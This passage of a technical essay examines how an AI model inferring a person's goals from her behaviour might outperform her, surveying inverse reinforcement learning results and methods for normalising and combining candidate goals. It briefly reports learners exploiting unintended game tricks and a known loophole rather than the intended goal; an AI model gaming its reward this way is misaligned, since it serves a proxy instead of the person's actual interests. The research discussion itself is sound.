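She is somewhat disappointed by better inputs and outputs as a source of advantage, because an assistant that relied on them alone might be much less capable than rival systems. She prefers to give the assistant more computing power, so that it can run the same computations faster than the person or run some that the person cannot run at all. It could then find a good plan that was always available to the person but that the person would never have worked out.

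New options also carry a risk, because goals that imply the same decision in all of Ruth's present choices, as A and D do, can imply different decisions about those options. The more the assistant can do that Ruth can't, the more its decisions depend on parts of her utility function that she has never had a chance to act on.

The safest gains come from options that are better than copying under at least one candidate and worse under none. If the true goal is among the candidates, such an option cannot leave the person worse off than copying would, and the assistant can recognise it without weights or a common unit. Walking to work is such an option if the only candidate goals are money, health and company, so the assistant could recommend it without knowing how much a euro matters compared with an hour. Brown and colleagues cite a related theorem by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire, which shows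 that a learner can find a policy that outperforms the person if it knows which features of the world are good and which are bad, even if it doesn't know how much each feature matters.

If the candidates are A, B and C, none of the 16 policies improves on Ruth's own under all three. She already has a perfect score on C, so any change would lower it. Removing C doesn't help. A and B agree on lunch and the shift, and she already gets those right. They disagree about the hike and the walk, so changing either choice would help under one candidate and hurt under the other. An improvement under both would have to come from something other than these four choices.

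### Learners that outperformed their demonstrators

Experiments have shown for years that a learner can do better than the behaviour it learns from. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called T-REX, which trains a neural network on demonstrations ranked from worst to best. The network learns to assign a higher total reward to the better demonstration in each pair. A second program then learns by trial and error to collect as much of that reward as possible.

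The researchers tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, they used 12 demonstrations from partly trained game-playing programs and hid the score from the reward network. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games, scoring 221 against 32 in Breakout and 587 against 84 in Enduro. It scored 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration had scored 13,235. These results come from the best of three training runs. With demonstrations by human novices, T-REX clearly beat the best human attempt in three of five games.

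T-REX sometimes scored highly without inferring the goal accurately. In Q*bert, it scored 32,346 against 800, although its learned reward predicted the true score poorly. It had found a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, that appeared in none of the demonstrations. The trick happened to earn points, but an assistant that exploited an equally inaccurate account of Ruth's goals might not serve her actual goals.

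T-REX relies on rankings, which one moderate policy does not supply. Even a single ranking from Ruth would help a great deal. If she said a week in which she also walked was better than her usual week, her answer would fit A and contradict B and C.

The same group's later method, D-REX, produces its own rankings. It trains a program to copy the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the copy's actions, and assumes that noisier behaviour is worse. Brown and colleagues report that D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, including two simulated robots. Its average improvement on the best demonstration across the Atari games was 39%, excluding Q*bert, where it exploited a known loophole. It did worse in Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14.

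D-REX doesn't need anyone to rank anything, so it seems closer to what an assistant could do with Ruth. But noise would make Ruth take the bus less often, and D-REX would treat that as evidence in favour of the bus. This conclusion can be false even when noise does make things worse, as D-REX assumes. Under A, Ruth matches three answers and a completely random policy matches only two on average, yet walking would be better for her. In a video game, similar situations recur many times, so a learner can often tell a player's scattered mistakes from her aims. Ruth's four choices have nothing in common that would let a learner do this.

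### Several imperfect people with the same goal

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) examines what a learner can prove about a goal by watching several people who share it. One expert is optimal, and the others fall short of the optimum by no more than a known amount. Suppose the optimal expert takes one action and a weaker expert, known to do at most 0.1 worse, takes another. The learner can conclude that the first action is better, but by at most 0.1. Weaker experts are informative only if they behave differently from the optimal one and still do nearly as well.

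Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not require an optimal expert. They keep only the rewards under which each person's shortfall is within a stated limit.

Suppose Ruth and two friends, Ana and Tom, have the same goal, and we know that each of them makes at most one mistake. Any of the 16 policies could be the target.

| Person | Policy | Targets within one mistake |
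|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1110 | 1110, 0110, 1010, 1100, 1111 |
| Ana | 1101 | 1101, 0101, 1001, 1100, 1111 |
| Tom | 1011 | 1011, 0011, 1001, 1010, 1111 |

Ruth and Ana together leave only 1100, the target of B, and 1111, the target of A. Tom rules out 1100, so the assistant knows that the goal is A. None of the three behaves optimally for A, so the assistant can improve on all of them.

Kim and colleagues prove that the behaviour of people far from the optimum can be enough to recover the rewards that make the optimal policy best, if that behaviour is varied enough and the stated limits on their mistakes are nearly exact. With a loose limit, several goals can remain even when everyone gives the same answer. If all three friends had answered 1111 and we still knew only that each made at most one mistake, five targets would remain. A limit that is too strict is worse, because it can exclude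 the true goal.

They also construct cases in which methods based on rankings or random error keep a substantial error, while their own method's error can be made arbitrarily small. Rankings don't help when people are equally good but make different mistakes, as Ruth, Ana and Tom do. But an assistant that watches only Ruth does not know how many mistakes she makes, and her friends may want different things.

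### People who are still learning

Watching one person for longer can help if her behaviour changes. In a further test of T-REX on simulated robots, Brown and colleagues replaced the rankings with the order in which a learning program had produced its attempts, assuming that later attempts were better. The results were mostly comparable to those with true rankings. If Ruth had refused the Friday shift for months and then begun to accept it, the change would be evidence, under the same assumption, that accepting serves her better, but a year of identical weeks provides no such evidence.

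*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can prove about such a person. One of its models assumes only that her average shortfall disappears over time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who always copies her previous action has a total shortfall at most 1 greater than hers. This again guarantees that the observer nearly matches her, but not that it does better. The observer also can't reliably learn more than which action is best. If she always takes the same action, the others could be worthless to her or exactly as good. Applied to Ruth, this model would imply that the bus is her best choice, since she never stops taking it.

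The observer can learn more if the person chooses randomly but favors the actions she thinks are better. In the other model, the probability of each action is proportional to e^(βR), where R is her current estimate of its reward and β is a known measure of how consistently she picks the better action. As her estimates improve, the observer can infer how much better one action is than another from how often she takes each. If β is 1 and she settles into taking the bus on 73% of days and walking on 27%, the bus is worth about one unit more to her. The guarantee holds only after she has tried every action at least once, so it doesn't yet apply to Ruth, who has never walked to work.

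## Putting candidate goals on a common scale

In the four-choice example, each matching answer was worth one point under every goal. This was only a convention to make the weighted sum easy to calculate, and it becomes harder to defend once the assistant has new options. Suppose the assistant can either leave things as they are (W) or do one of three things for Ruth that she could never have done herself (X, Y or Z). The table gives each option's score under goals A, B and C, followed by three versions of the weighted sum, all using the weights 4/11, 2/11 and 5/11.

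| Option | A | B | C | Weighted sum | With A's scores halved | With every range set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 4 | 5.45 | 3.64 | 0.36 |
| Y | 0 | 4 | 9 | 4.82 | 4.82 | 0.64 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.45 | 3.73 | 0.42 |
| W | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.45 | 2.91 | 0.25 |

X has the highest plain weighted sum. Halving all of A's scores doesn't change which option is best under A, but it gives Y the highest weighted sum. We can't use the weights to choose between the two versions of A's scores, because the competence scores they are based on don't depend on a goal's unit.

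If we multiply A's scores by a number s and leave the other goals' scores unchanged, X wins when s is above 0.825 and Y wins when it is below. Choosing s sets an exchange rate between goals. Normalisation sets these rates by a general rule, so that all the goals are on a common scale.

### Four methods of normalisation

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) study rules that use only the statistics of each goal's scores. They focus on moral theories, but point out that economists face the same problem when comparing different people's utilities.

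Each rule divides a utility function U by a measure of how much its scores vary. Let q(π) be the probability assigned to option or policy π, and let μ be the average score, Σ q(π)U(π). The last three columns show the divisors when X, Y, Z and W are equally likely.

| Method | Divide U by | What becomes equal across goals | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | max U − min U | Gap between best and worst | 10 | 4 | 5 |
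| Max-mean | max U − μ | Gap between best and average | 5.75 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| Variance | σ, where σ² = Σ q(π)[U(π) − μ]² | Typical distance from the average | 3.63 | 1.64 | 2.06 |
| Mean difference | Σ q(π)q(ρ)\|U(π) − U(ρ)\| | Average gap between two random options | 3.88 | 1.63 | 2.00 |

*Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, an essay by Stuart Armstrong, gives most of these methods an intuitive meaning. It considers how much utility someone who cares about only one goal would give up, as measured by that goal, to change who makes the decisions. The range is what she would give up to take control from an enemy who wants her goal to fail as badly as possible. Max-mean is what she would give up to take control from someone who chooses at random. The mean difference is what she would give up, on average, to get the better outcome when two are drawn at random. Armstrong finds no similar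 interpretation for variance, because it depends on squared scores.

With Ruth's weights, all four methods select Y. If describing C took five bits instead of four, the weights would be 47% for A, 24% for B and 29% for C. Variance normalisation would then select X, while the other three methods would still select Y.

### Duplicates and irrelevant distinctions

Armstrong worked on these methods with the three philosophers and reached a different conclusion. He found that range normalisation has the best formal properties, although it is the crudest of the methods.

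One of these properties concerns duplicates. Suppose the assistant can carry out X in two ways that score the same under every goal. Listing both ways doesn't change any goal's best or worst score, so range normalisation is unaffected, but it does change the averages and the other three divisors. With the weights of 47%, 24% and 29%, variance normalisation selects X if X is listed once, but Y if X is listed twice.

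The obvious remedy is to split X's original probability between its two versions. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) accepts that this works when we describe one option more finely. But he argues that it doesn't help when a new option has the same value as an old one. The two together are then more probable than the old one was alone, so the variance can still change.

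The other property concerns distinctions that don't matter. Suppose half of Ruth's decisions are about work and half are about leisure. One goal gives a point for each yes to a work decision, and another gives a point for each yes to a leisure decision. If a policy gives the same yes-or-no answer to every decision of one kind, its average score under either goal is 0 or 0.5, and the standard deviation across the four possible policies is 0.25 for both goals.

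If the policy now gives separate answers for leisure on rainy and dry days, which are equally common, the possible scores for the leisure goal become 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and their standard deviation falls to 0.18. Rain is irrelevant to both goals, yet variance normalisation gives the leisure goal 41% more influence than before, and mean-difference normalisation gives it a third more. The goal's range and max-mean gap stay the same. Armstrong considers this a serious fault in variance normalisation, since the world is full of details that are irrelevant to every goal.

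This objection applies when we calculate the variance over complete policies. MacAskill and colleagues instead calculate the variance within each decision and then average over the decisions that might arise. A yes-or-no leisure decision has the same variance on rainy days as on dry ones, so splitting the days by weather leaves the average unchanged, but the problem with duplicates remains.

Range normalisation also has a weakness, because it depends entirely on the highest- and lowest-scoring options under each goal. Suppose a fifth option, V, scores 0 under A and B and −91 under C. V is worst or tied for worst under all three goals, so nobody would choose it. But adding it increases C's range from 5 to 100, which makes every other difference under C small by comparison, and range normalisation switches from Y to X. With Ruth's original weights, variance and mean difference also switch to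 X, and max-mean switches to Z. Armstrong accepts that no method of this kind can avoid depending on options that nobody would choose.

### The appeal of max-mean and its baseline

Despite his results, Armstrong is more attracted to max-mean. An agent's task is to improve on random choice, so the gap between the average and the best measures how much there is to gain. He sees no similar reason to care about the worst possible outcome, and he worries that a scale that depends on it invites extortion.

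MacAskill and colleagues reject max-mean because it treats opposite goals unequally. Goal B gives one option a very low score and the other three similar, higher scores, so its average score is close to its maximum and its divisor is only 1.25. Reversing the sign of every score raises the divisor to 2.75. One point therefore counts 2.2 times as much under B as under its opposite. The other three methods treat the two goals alike. Defenders of max-mean have to explain why avoiding a rare disaster should count for more than securing an equally rare benefit.

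The random baseline also has problems. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong asks what choosing at random would mean. If an agent acts by typing, typing at random will produce short commands more often than long ones. If one option leads to twenty further choices and another leads to none, we could count the first as one possibility or as twenty. A random policy also includes actions that make no sense under any of the goals.

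He proposes a different baseline, the random dictator, which picks a goal at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and follows that goal's best policy. Each goal's divisor is then the gap between its best score and its expected score under this procedure. Duplicates no longer matter, and the baseline never includes an action that is bad under every goal.

But this method counts the weights twice, as Armstrong himself points out. Suppose two goals have weights 2/3 and 1/3, and the best policy for each scores 1 on that goal and 0 on the other. The random dictator then scores 2/3 on the first goal and 1/3 on the second, so the divisors are 1/3 and 2/3. Dividing the weights by these gives 2 and 0.5, so the first goal has four times the influence of the second, though only twice the weight.

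Another difficulty is that the exchange rate between A and C can depend on how a dictator with goal B, who cares about neither A nor C, would break a tie. In Ruth's case, Y and Z tie for best under B, so we have to decide which the dictator would choose. Before we apply the weights, a point under C counts for 3.5 points under A if the choice is Y, but only 2.2 if it is Z.

### Equal say and the case for variance

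MacAskill and colleagues judge the methods by a principle of equal say, which requires that two theories with equal weight have, in some sense, equal influence over decisions.

The argument for the principle compares two theories about population. Average utilitarianism aims to maximise people's average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism aims to maximise the sum. Suppose the same amount is at stake under both theories in a world with only one person. In a world of billions, far more will then be at stake under total utilitarianism in most decisions that affect population size, so it will determine what we should do even if we think it is probably wrong. If we instead assume that the stakes are equal in a world of 10^100 people, average utilitarianism will dominate. The principle is meant to avoid favouring either theory through an arbitrary choice of unit.

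The same principle underlies their main objection to range normalisation. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. Under range normalisation, lying is as bad on the second theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the first, so Sophie must tell the truth, even if her confidence in the second theory were far below 1%.

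Variance normalisation reduces this problem because it measures how far apart the scores usually are. Suppose one goal scores half of all options 0 and the other half 1. A second goal scores almost every option near 0, but one in a million scores 1 and another one in a million scores −1. Range normalisation divides the two goals' scores by 1 and 2 respectively, while variance normalisation divides them by 0.5 and 0.0014. Ordinary differences under the second goal, relative to the first, therefore count about 700 times as much under variance normalisation as under range normalisation.

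But the same adjustment also raises the value of the rare options. After variance normalisation, the step from 0 to 1 is worth 2 units under the first goal and about 707 under the second. When its best option is available, the second goal can add about 7 units to the weighted sum even at a weight of 1%, while the first can add at most 2. Under range normalisation, a goal with a weight of 1% can add at most 0.01. MacAskill and colleagues could accept the influence that variance normalisation gives the second goal, since they want theories to be able to treat some decisions as especially important. That influence is more worrying in an assistant that can do things Ruth can't, because options that are extremely rare among her policies may be common among its own.

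They also give two formal arguments for variance. A theory that gives every option the same score has no effect on what we choose, so they measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from the nearest set of equal scores. For A, that set scores all four options at A's average, 4.25. The squared differences add up to 52.75, and the square root of that sum is the straight-line distance, 7.26. With a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so theories with equal distances have equal variances.

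The result depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the absolute differences instead of their squares, the argument supports making the average distance from the median equal across goals. If we take only the largest difference, it supports range normalisation. MacAskill and colleagues find straight-line distance the most natural because it treats all directions in the space of scores alike, but they admit that this argument alone does not establish their conclusion. It is hard to see why an assistant choosing between X and Y should care about directions that don't correspond to any option.

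The second argument comes from the theory of voting. Suppose we know nothing about which other theories have weight, and we give one theory a tiny amount more weight. This changes the choice between two options only if they were almost tied, with a gap smaller than the effect of the added weight. That effect is proportional to the difference between the options under that theory, so the probability of changing the choice is too. Making this probability equal for all theories leads to mean-difference normalisation.

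When a theory changes the choice, the improvement by that theory's standards may also be larger or smaller. The probability of a change multiplied by the improvement, measured on the same common scale, is proportional to the squared difference in value between the two options. For two random options, the average squared difference is twice the variance, so making the expected improvement equal across theories leads to variance normalisation. MacAskill and colleagues prefer this version because a change matters more when the improvement is large. Variance normalisation is also the only method that both formal arguments can support.

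This shows that variance normalisation is a sensible choice if one wants equal influence averaged over many unknown situations. But the assistant already knows the rival goals, their weights and the options. In Ruth's case, Y leads by a clear margin under variance normalisation, so slightly more weight for A would not change the result. More importantly, it isn't clear that candidate goals should have equal influence. MacAskill and colleagues discuss the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and they disagree among themselves about whether equal influence reflects how theories actually compare. The objection is stronger here, because Ruth is the only person whose interests are in question. If little would be at stake for her under B, giving B more influence for the sake of fairness does not help her.

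### Scaling once or for every decision

An assistant could calculate a new scale for each decision, using only the options available at that moment, as in the table for X, Y, Z and W. MacAskill and colleagues call such methods narrow and show that they can lead to cyclic choices.

Suppose three goals with weights of 40%, 30% and 30% give the following scores to ways of spending a Saturday.

| Goal | Weight | Museum | Cinema | Swimming |
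|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 30% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 30% | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If only two options are available, every narrow method makes the difference between them equal under all three goals, so the choice becomes a weighted vote. The cinema beats the museum with 70% of the weight, swimming beats the cinema with 70%, and the museum beats swimming with 60%, which forms a cycle. The cycle disappears if the assistant sets the scale once, using all three options. The museum then scores 0.9, the cinema 1.0 and swimming 1.1, so swimming wins.

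A narrow method also ignores how much better one option is than another under each goal. X scores 6 points higher than Z under A, but Z scores 4 points higher than X under B and 1 point higher under C. Narrow scaling treats all three differences as equal, so it selects Z because B and C together have 64% of the weight.

Gustafsson describes a further case, in which narrow scaling leads the assistant to follow a plan that is worse under both goals than an available alternative. Suppose two goals have equal weight, and the assistant is about to receive evidence that will raise the weight of one of them to 60%. It will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 under both goals, and a risky option, worth 5 under the favoured goal and 1 under the other. Narrow scaling treats the gain of 1 and the loss of 3 as equal, so the assistant takes the risky option. But whichever goal is correct, the evidence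 favours it only 60% of the time. The plan's expected score is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 under either goal, compared with 4 for the safe option.

Setting the scale in advance avoids this result. Gustafsson objects that the assistant's decision would then depend partly on options it can no longer choose. How strong this objection is depends on what the scale represents. If an hour of company is worth 20 euros to Ruth, that doesn't change when a café closes, so the assistant can reasonably keep using the same rate. But if the rate is only calculated from the options that once seemed possible, Gustafsson is right to ask why those options should still matter.

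Fixed scales can also produce extreme results when the assistant learns how much is at stake. A reader of Armstrong's essay imagined fixing the scale between total utilitarianism and competing theories before knowing how many people the universe can support. Total utilitarianism would then dominate almost completely if the universe turned out to be much larger than expected, and have almost no influence if it turned out to be much smaller. Armstrong considered setting a separate scale for each possible size, but that gives total utilitarianism less influence in large universes, where the stakes are highest by its own measure, and he did not settle on a solution.

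### Using the reference distribution to set the scale

All the methods except range normalisation need probabilities for the options. MacAskill and colleagues suggest using the probabilities that the decision-maker would assign before having any evidence. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what someone should do now depends on those probabilities, and he agrees with Marcus Pivato that MacAskill and colleagues give no independent reason for choosing them. An assistant that uses the PreDCA rule already has the reference distribution, which might also set the scale.

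In the four-choice example, setting the scale from the 16 policies Ruth could have followed would make all three goals count equally. If the policies are equally likely, A, B and C each have an average score of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and a range of 4, so a point is worth the same under each goal whichever method is used. If the new options are scored in the same points, the plain weighted sum is correct and the assistant should choose X. But if it sets the scale from X, Y, Z and W, all four methods lead it to choose Y. The decision therefore depends on whether the scale is set from the policies open to Ruth or the options open to the assistant.

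Some methods have a more serious problem: they count the difficulty of a goal twice. Suppose a goal is all or nothing, and a small share s of the reference policies achieves it. If Ruth achieves it, the PreDCA rule divides the goal's support by s. The standard deviation of the goal's scores is about √s, so variance normalisation then divides by √s as well. Mean-difference normalisation would instead divide by about 2s.

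Suppose Ruth achieves two such goals with equal description lengths. One in a thousand policies achieves the first and one in a million achieves the second, so the second gets 1,000 times the weight of the first. Variance normalisation raises this ratio to about 32,000, and mean-difference normalisation raises it to about a million. Ruth's success at a difficult goal is evidence that she was aiming at it, but it doesn't show that success would matter more to her than success at an easier goal. Range and max-mean normalisation avoid this problem because their divisors are 1 or very close to 1 for both goals.

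Max-mean still depends on how much probability the reference distribution gives each policy. Suppose we give half the probability to "say yes to everything" because it is simple, and spread the other half evenly over all 16 policies. A's average rises from 2 to 3 and B's stays at 2, so the gap between best and average is now 1 for A and 2 for B. Max-mean therefore makes a point under A worth twice as much as a point under B. The standard deviations become 1.22 for A and 0.71 for B, so variance normalisation makes a point under A worth only 0.58 of a point under B. Giving simple policies more probability was meant to exclude contrived goals, but it also changes how much Ruth's ordinary goals count against each other, and the two methods change this in opposite directions.

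Using the reference distribution as a scale requires a reason to think the spread of scores among random policies reflects how much the goal would matter to her. Neither the PreDCA rule nor the arguments for equal say provide one.

### Whether comparison is possible at all

Some philosophers think that no exchange rate between moral theories could be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* cites Edward Gracely and Brian Hedden as holding that the problem of comparing theories can't be solved. Gustafsson compares moral theories to currencies. Believing in two theories doesn't commit anyone to an exchange rate between their units, just as the existence of two currencies doesn't determine how many units of one should buy a unit of the other. On this view, normalisation sets an exchange rate even though there is no correct one to find.

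One reply is to compare theories through what they have in common. Suppose someone is certain that welfare has value but unsure whether beauty does too. It is natural to treat a unit of welfare as worth the same whether or not beauty has value, and then to measure beauty against it. Tarsney argues that theories which share principles in this way often allow precise comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the approach does not obviously help with very different theories, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics.

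Candidate goals for one person may have more in common than moral theories do. Ruth has the same body and limited energy whatever her goal is. If an hour of tiring work is equally unpleasant for her under A, B and C, the assistant can measure each goal by how many hours she would work to achieve it, whereas moral theories have no shared burden of this kind.

The shared unit must have the same value under every hypothesis. Suppose an hour of company is worth either 10 or 40 euros to Ruth, with equal probability. If a euro has the same value in both cases, the hour is worth 25 euros on average. If the hour has the same value in both cases, a euro is worth 0.0625 hours on average, which puts the hour at 16 euros. The assistant should therefore spend 20 euros of her money to give her that hour under the first assumption, but not under the second. Money is a doubtful unit for Ruth because the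 assistant doesn't know how much she cares about it. Effort seems better, though some people enjoy hard work that serves a goal they care about.

Range normalisation compares what Ruth could achieve by devoting herself entirely to each goal, and it assumes that complete success would be worth the same to her in every case. It doesn't measure how hard she would work for each goal. Someone whose only goal was a quiet evening might work much less hard for it than someone whose only goal was to see her children.

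Effort is hard to measure directly. At most one of the three goals is Ruth's only goal, so the assistant can't observe how hard she would work for each of the others if it were her only one. She is also only partly competent at choosing how much effort to make. If she takes the bus from habit, her reluctance to walk is weak evidence of what walking is worth to her. Still, a rough estimate of effort might be enough to choose between X and Y. If points under B and C are worth the same, the assistant only needs to know whether a point under A is worth more or less than 0.825 of a point under either.

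## Combining the candidates into one decision

Even with a common scale, the assistant needs a rule for turning three weighted goals into one action, and some rules don't need a common scale. The four options from the previous section, where W leaves things as they are, show how the rules differ.

| Option | A (weight 36%) | B (18%) | C (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Y | 0 | 4 | 9 |
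| Z | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| W | 3 | 3 | 4 |

### Maximising the weighted sum

The expected-value rule chooses the option with the highest weighted sum. In the previous section, that was X on the plain scores, with a sum of 5.45, and Y when every range was set to 1.

An assistant that follows this rule acts as if it had a single goal, the averaged utility function Ū = Σ w_i U_i. It also minimises average regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best available one under a given goal. The regret of X is 0 under A, 4 under B and 5 under C, so its weighted average regret is 3.0. The averages for Y, Z and W are 3.6, 4.0 and 5.0. Each average equals 8.45 minus the option's weighted sum, where 8.45 is the weighted average of the best scores available under the three goals (10, 4 and 9) and is the same for every option.

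Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir used this equivalence in 2007, when they introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Their learner starts with a probability distribution over rewards, updates it on the person's behaviour, and plans for the average reward. Lazzati and Metelli prove in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) that the equivalence holds for any weighting of the rewards, even if the learner has to act in a new environment or under new restrictions.

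Lazzati and Metelli also work out the average for a learner that knows nothing about the person's goals beforehand and assumes she acts perfectly. Treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely would make some policies more likely than others to be optimal before anyone has observed any behaviour, so they use a set of rewards that favours no policy. They then average the rewards in the set that fit what the person did. Apart from the choice of zero and unit, the result is 1 for whatever she does in each situation she meets, and 0 for anything else she could have done there.

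For Ruth's four choices, that average is goal C. So if the assistant assumes she makes no mistakes and has no other information, averaging makes it copy her. In one simulation, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of the movement commands on a grid, and an agent planning for the average reward still largely repeated the expert's commands. Any improvement on copying has to come from the weights, which under the PreDCA rule favour short descriptions and allow for mistakes.

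The equivalence also assumes that the assistant will learn nothing more before it acts. If it could find out which goal was right before choosing, its expected score would be 8.45 instead of 5.45. A single function averaged in advance leaves out this possibility.

MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend using the expected-value rule for moral theories whenever it can be applied. Choice-worthiness is how strongly a theory supports an option. The rule's main attraction is that it treats uncertainty about values like any other uncertainty. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, compares following the rule to locking a bicycle, which is sensible even if a thief probably won't come past, because losing the bicycle would be much worse than the trouble of locking it. Likewise, someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible may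 still have reason to avoid it if being mistaken would mean doing something seriously wrong.

This comparison works better for Ruth than for moral theories, provided she has exactly one of the three goals. Her goal would then be an ordinary fact about her, like a nut allergy. If there is no such fact, the weights are not probabilities, and the weighted sum is only one way to balance the goals.

### Acting on the likeliest goal

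A simpler rule is to act on the candidate with the most weight. Moral philosophers call this My Favourite Theory. C has the most weight, so the assistant chooses Y. The rule doesn't need a common scale, because A and B play no part in the decision.

However, the result depends on how finely the candidates are divided. Suppose C is split into two goals, one for a person who prefers the left side of the bus and one for a person who prefers the right, and both give the four options the same scores as C. Each gets half of C's weight, about 23%. A now has the most weight, at 36%, so the assistant switches to X, although nothing relevant to the decision has changed. Splitting C doesn't affect the weighted sum.

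If one merged only the goals that score all the available options alike, two goals that differed by a hundredth of a point would still count separately. Merging all goals that agree on the best option would solve this, but it would turn the rule into one that picks the option most likely to be best. MacAskill and Ord argue against both versions.

Small changes in the weights can also reverse the choice. Earlier, A moved ahead of C when we averaged over levels of competence, and also when we added one bit to C's description. Either change would make the assistant choose X.

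How much is at stake also makes no difference under My Favourite Theory. The assistant would still choose Y even if X scored a million under A. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe someone who has 51% confidence in a theory on which one act is slightly better than another, and 49% confidence in a theory on which it is enormously worse. If she follows My Favourite Theory, she will choose that act.

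Gustafsson's example of the safe and the risky option also applies here, because an assistant that acts only on the goal best supported by the evidence takes the risky option.

### Weighted voting

Picking the option most likely to be best is a form of voting in which each goal's vote is proportional to its weight. X is best under A, Y is best under C, and Y and Z tie under B. Y therefore gets between 45% and 64% of the vote, depending on how we split B's share between Y and Z, while X gets 36%. Y also wins if we compare the options in pairs. It beats X and W by 64% to 36%, and Z by 45% to 36%, with B neutral.

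Other voting rules give other results. The Borda rule gives an option one point for each option it beats under a goal and half a point for each tie, then multiplies the points by the goal's weight. Z wins with 2.09 points, ahead of Y with 1.82. If W is unavailable, Y wins by 1.18 to 1.09. W is worse than Z under all three goals, so its availability seems like a poor reason to choose Z over Y.

William MacAskill has treated moral theories as voters when they only rank the options, and *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), his book with Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, bases a chapter on that work. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider voting unsuitable for theories that also specify how much better one option is than another. All of Ruth's candidate goals specify this. Under A, X beats Z by 6 points, but a vote would count a lead of 0.01 the same way.

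### Voting agents in simulated dilemmas

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built voting into learning agents. Their agents faced trolley problems on a small grid, in which a runaway trolley will hit a group of people unless the agent intervenes. The researchers divided each agent's confidence between a utilitarian reward, which counted everyone harmed, and a deontological reward, which counted only harm the agent itself caused.

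One method, Nash voting, gives each theory the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions over a whole episode. Each vote counts in proportion to the agent's confidence in the theory. A separate learner for each theory tries to use its votes as effectively as possible. The method is named after Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy.

In the basic problem, the agent could divert the trolley away from a group of people and onto a track where it would hit one person. The theory with more weight always won, regardless of the group's size, because both learners used their entire voting budgets. Ecoffet and Lehman then put two dilemmas in each episode and did not reveal in advance how many people the second would involve. The learners now saved votes when little was at stake in the first dilemma, so the size of the group affected the outcome.

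Nash voting also had trouble with compromise. In another version, the agent could stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it, which harmed the fewest people but was the worst act under the deontological reward. The agent could also divert the trolley, which would harm two people. If the group had more than two people, diverting was second best under both rewards, but Nash voting almost never chose it.

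The other method, variance voting, normalises the variance of each theory's long-run scores and then chooses the option with the highest weighted sum. Despite its name, it is a form of the expected-value rule. Its choices depended on the number of people at risk, and it chose the compromise when the two theories had similar weights.

The weakness of variance voting appeared when Ecoffet and Lehman added a doomsday option that neither theory would ever select, scored at −300 under the utilitarian reward and −10 under the deontological one. The agent then often left the trolley alone where it had previously diverted it, while Nash voting was unaffected. In a single dilemma with ten people at risk, the extra option multiplies the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores by 31 but that of the deontological scores by only 9, so the utilitarian reward loses influence over the choice between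 the original options.

The researchers wrote both rewards themselves and fixed the weights, so the experiments test only the rules for combining goals. The results still suggest that strategic voting is a poor model for Ruth's assistant. The assistant can directly calculate what each goal implies, so it doesn't need to let the outcome depend on tactics.

### Nash bargaining

In 2009, Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote, under procedures he left open. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) bases its version on proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If Ruth's candidate goals had delegates who simply voted for their best options, X would have a 36% chance of winning and Y at least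 a 45% chance.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the voting and use the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950 for people who can all gain from a deal but prefer different deals. It depends on a disagreement point d, the outcome that holds if they do not agree. The solution considers only options that are at least as good as d for everyone, and selects the one with the highest product of gains over d. To take account of the weights, one raises each gain to the power of the goal's weight:

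maximise Π [U_i(o) − U_i(d)]^(w_i)

Suppose the disagreement point for Ruth is W.

| Option | Gain under A | Gain under B | Gain under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +7 | −3 | 0 |
| Y | −3 | +1 | +5 |
| Z | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Only Z is better than W under all three goals, so the assistant selects Z, although both X and Y have higher weighted sums. The assistant doesn't need to put the goals on a common scale, because doubling A's scores multiplies every product by the same number, 2^(4/11), and the order stays the same. Splitting C into two identical goals doesn't change the order either, because their powers add up to C's original power.

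The assistant may also be able to choose by lottery. Each goal then scores a lottery by its expected score. For X, Y, Z and any lottery among them,

4 × (score under A) + 5 × (score under B) + 4 × (score under C) = 56

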